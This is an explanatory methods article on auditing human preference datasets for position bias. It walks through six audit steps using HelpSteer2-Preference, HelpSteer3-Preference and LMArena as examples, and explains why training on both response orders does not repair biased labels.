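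For most collections, the best compromise is to use one documented interface for most labels and randomly assign a small share to an alternative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes a similar proposal in reply to the objection that consistency checks cost too much. With 10,000 independent labels, moving 1,000 to the alternative is enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in a figure calculated from all labels, such as how often the longer response wins. Detecting the same difference for one pair of models would take a larger experiment on that pair. If the alternative changes which model wins, the collector should publish both win rates and combine them only when the intended use determines how to weight them.

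## Checking a dataset that is already collected

Most people who train on preference labels didn't collect them. They can't reassign positions or change the interface, but they can often find out whether position favoured some of the responses. The six-step audit below uses NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference as its main example. In that dataset, annotators chose between "Response 1" and "Response 2" on a scale without ties.

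### Step 1: Find out which order the data record

An auditor needs to check separately whether positions were assigned at random and whether the order in the file is the one annotators saw. If the responses were shuffled after people voted, as may have happened in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, the order in the file is unrelated to the order on screen.

Column names can mislead. LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with a field called "evaluation_order", which counts the votes within a conversation and doesn't record which response came first. The models are labeled "model_a" and "model_b", but the announcement doesn't say whether A was on the left or how the site chose the sides.

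A release that contains only "chosen" and "rejected" columns can't be checked for order effects, because it doesn't record which response appeared first. The columns could contain the same text whether 86 of 100 chosen responses had appeared first or only 50. A loader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* shows how this information can be lost. It reads two numbered responses and a signed preference, then returns a chosen and a rejected response without their numbers. When the preference is zero, it returns Response 1 as both. The original dataset still has the numbers, so an auditor should look for the earliest available copy.

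The two columns can also create a new order effect. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an AI evaluator trained on pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in random order, but tested with the preferred reply always first. It seemed to be right 94.9% of the time. In 75.8% of the 8,552 test pairs, however, it chose whichever reply came first in both orders, and the test counted all of those choices as correct. Running both orders separates the two parts of its score *s*, where *c* is the chosen reply and *r* the rejected one:

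$$s(c,r)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[s(c,r)+s(r,c)\big]}_{\text{order}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[s(c,r)-s(r,c)\big]}_{\text{content}} .$$

This works because the evaluator can judge the pair again. The annotators' original order is still lost.

### Step 2: Count the wins for each position

Wang and colleagues report that in HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. The rest were ties after they combined several annotators' answers. The response in the first position therefore won 46.7% of the tasks that had a winner. With about 9,100 tasks, the gap of 5.1 percentage points has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

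An auditor can learn more by repeating the count for each strength of preference. "Slightly better" verdicts favoured Response 2 by 18.5% to 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences so inconsistent when judgments were repeated that it tested models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict. Response 2's lead would come mostly from slight preferences if annotators settled close calls by position, but also if slightly stronger models were placed second, since they would win mostly by small margins.

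Separate counts for each type of task can reveal effects that cancel in the total. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor dataset, give the average verdict on a scale from −3 for Response 1 to +3 for Response 2:

| Type of task | Pairs | Average verdict | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
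| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |

They call the position bias low because these averages are small compared with the standard deviation of about 2, but the standard deviation measures how much individual verdicts vary. To judge whether an average differs from zero by more than chance, an auditor has to divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs, as in the last column. By that test, the lean towards Response 1 in code is clearly more than chance. Since verdicts on code cluster around a strength of two, it amounts to a lead of roughly six percentage points.

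A universal habit of favouring the later response would have pushed the code labels towards Response 2 as well. Uneven placement of models could easily produce opposite leans. A difference between annotators could also produce them, if people who check long code tend to choose the first response that works.

### Step 3: Check whether better responses stood more often in one position

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have leaned towards Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference because they had read it more recently, or because stronger models had supplied it more often than Response 1.

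A moderate imbalance is enough for the second explanation to work. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of the pairs that have a winner, regardless of position. If its response was shown second in two thirds of those pairs, Response 2 would win 53.3% of them, the same share as in the data, without any position effect.

Such an imbalance is plausible because the sources differed widely. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. A model with 22 billion parameters wrote 38.2% of the responses, one with 340 billion wrote 17.4%, and people wrote 5.9%. *HelpSteer2* reports these shares for the whole dataset, not for each position.

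The separate helpfulness ratings can't show whether annotators favoured Response 2 because of its position or because stronger models supplied it. Response 2 had the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. If stronger models supplied Response 2, both the ratings and the preferences should favour it. But the same annotators rated the two responses one after the other before stating their preference, so if the later response made a stronger impression, that could have raised its rating too. Adjusting the preferences for the ratings could therefore hide a real position effect.

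A better check uses something that the annotators' reading order can't influence, such as response length. If chance decided the positions, Response 1 and Response 2 should have about the same average length. With 9,125 pairs and a standard deviation in length of about 1,060 characters, a difference of more than about 31 characters would be hard to attribute to chance. An auditor can also score every response separately with a reward model trained on other data. If Response 2 scores higher on average, uneven placement becomes more likely. Equal averages would count against it, though less strongly, because the reward model may fail to detect differences that people notice.

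A random sample from a balanced dataset can be unbalanced by chance. *PerSo* has 200 pairs of attempts to change someone's mind, and the successful attempt is listed first in exactly 100. Three people judged a random sample of 20 pairs, most of which listed the successful attempt second. A random sample of this size splits 14 to 6 or more unevenly about one time in ten. Because all three people judged the same 20 pairs, pooling their answers doesn't reduce the imbalance.

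This affects their accuracy as well as the apparent position effect. The best of the three chose correctly 75% of the time. If the successful attempt was shown second in 15 of the 20 pairs, someone who always picked the second attempt would have scored 75% without reading anything. Reporting accuracy separately for each position would show whether this explains the score.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered a set of difficult science questions with the four options shown in their stored order, which always put the correct answer first. They chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other question sets, where the order was randomized. The paper treats this difference as a sign of position bias. But 38.2% is also the share of these questions they answered correctly, so people with no position bias who knew some of the answers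 could have produced the same result.

### Step 4: Compare both orders within the same pair of models

If the dataset records which model wrote each response, an auditor can take one pair of models at a time and compare a model's win rate as Response 1 with its win rate as Response 2. This table shows the comparison for two imaginary datasets. In both, the stronger model wins 60% overall, and Response 2 wins as often as it does in HelpSteer2-Preference.

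| | Stronger model second in two thirds of pairs | Annotators favour the later response |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's win rate when first | 60% | 56.7% |
| Stronger model's win rate when second | 60% | 63.3% |
| Response 2's share of wins | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The source name is therefore the stored variable that would help most with HelpSteer2-Preference. If each pair of sources appears in both orders, the dataset's 7,118 pairs with a winner are enough to detect the difference of about 6.6 points in the right-hand column. The comparison still assumes that order was unrelated to the prompts. If the largest model appeared second only in the last batch, and that batch had harder prompts, the auditor would have to compare orders within each batch.

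Comparisons of a model with itself are especially useful because neither side can have the stronger model. The small public file *vote data* contains a few. It lists the left model, the right model and the vote, which is the information this step needs, but it has no description.

### Step 5: Fit a position term

An auditor can fit the order-effect Bradley-Terry model to all these comparisons at once, with a score for each source, and check how much the position term changes the scores. The position term should be close to zero in the left-hand dataset above and should favour the second position in the right-hand one. Estimating the term separately for each type of task guards against cancellation like that in HelpSteer3-Preference.

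If the dataset doesn't record which source produced each response, each response needs its own quality score. If each pair also appears in only one order, the labels can't separate the position effect from differences in those scores. Assuming that the responses in both positions were equally good on average would give an estimate of the position effect, but that assumption is in doubt.

### Step 6: Run a small experiment or report what is missing

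When the stored variables don't show whether Response 2 wins more often because of its position or its quality, an auditor can show a random sample of the pairs to new annotators, using the same interface and ordering each pair by coin flip. Two counts then test these explanations, which may both be true. If the response now shown second wins more than half the time, annotators favour the later response. If the texts originally called Response 2 win more than half the time, counting both positions, they were better on average.

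Detecting a second-position share of 53.3% takes about 1,800 forced choices. That published figure comes from combined answers, so detecting the effect in individual answers may take more. If three annotators judged independently and the majority decided, an individual share of 52.2% would produce a combined share of 53.3%, and detecting 52.2% takes about 4,000 choices.

An audit report should list what remains unknown. Without repeated labels, an auditor can't tell whether annotators' opposite habits cancel out. Data from a single layout can't show what another layout would have produced. According to Wang and colleagues, the HelpSteer2 release also leaves out about half of the annotations collected. Position may have affected which ones were excluded. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the auditor should conclude that Response 2 had a small advantage whose cause is unknown.

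### Why training on both orders does not repair the labels

Developers often respond to position bias with swap augmentation. They add a second copy of every training example, with the responses in the opposite order and the label switched to match. If *a* beat *b*, then *a* wins once when listed first and once when listed second in the training data.

Swap augmentation reduces order bias in a judge model that reads both responses together, but does not remove it. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained such a model on 3,500 of GPT-4's judgments. Swap augmentation raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was reversed from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share that favoured whichever answer came first fell from 19.8% to 15.3%.

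The label in the second copy is still the answer from the original screen. Suppose annotators choose *a* with probability *p*₁ when it is first and *p*₂ when it is second, and the collector showed it first in a share *q* of comparisons. In both copies of the data, *a* then wins with probability

$$q\,p_1+(1-q)\,p_2 .$$

Among the 100 imaginary annotators from earlier, *p*₁ was 65% and *p*₂ was 55%. If the collector always showed *a* first, a perfectly symmetric judge trained on the augmented data would predict 65% for *a* in either order. Balanced collection would have given 60%, so the judge's predictions would still include the advantage *a* got from being shown first. Even with randomized collection, the second copy of each comparison repeats the random error in the first, so it shouldn't count as another label.

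A standard reward model gains nothing from the procedure, because its training loss doesn't depend on the input order.

Wang and colleagues tested swap augmentation on a model that reads both responses and writes a justification before naming a winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench with the swapped copies and 86.8 without them. With the copies, its score was higher on the benchmark's hard chat questions (82.2, up from 76.1) but slightly lower on ordinary chat and reasoning. They think the overall gain probably came from reduced position bias. However, the swapped copies also doubled the number of training examples, and RewardBench doesn't measure whether a verdict stays the same when the responses change places. The test is evidence about how to train this kind of model, but it doesn't show whether the original annotators favoured Response 2.

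### What the documentation should state

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Position | The chance procedure, whether it ran for each comparison or each annotator, each response's place on the screen and the model that wrote it |
| Layout | Side by side, stacked or one after the other; when the text appeared; whether formatting was rendered; the interface version for each label |
| Rating scale | Every option and its direction, any default, and how the collector combined answers and treated ties |
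| Question wording | The exact question, the guidelines and any training |

Recent releases usually describe the rating scale best. HelpSteer3-Preference lists all seven options, explains how the researchers combined the answers, and includes the guidelines. It also keeps the responses' numbers, but it names uneven sampling of models across positions as a possible cause of the labels' lean toward one position. The researchers could have checked this if they had assigned positions at random and recorded each response's source.

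HelpSteer3-Preference also shows why a dataset's documentation should cover annotator training. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and code tasks, and their verdicts cluster near "better" for one response or the other. The multilingual annotators, managed by a company called Translated, gave verdicts that cluster near zero (no preference). Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, but easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

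*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes the screen and the question more clearly. Its participants saw two responses side by side and used a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle, to indicate which they would prefer to receive. LMArena names both models and lists four possible outcomes, but its announcement doesn't give the wording of the question. The data also span a change of website, but the announcement doesn't list the interface version among the key fields, so an auditor might have to infer it from other fields.

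Republished copies of a dataset can omit details that were in the original release. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* presents 128,287 of LMArena's comparisons as outcomes for pairs of models and does not mention position. It also codes both a loss and a "both are bad" vote as zero. Anyone republishing a dataset should keep the original outcome and position columns alongside any simplified ones, so that later users can repeat the audit.
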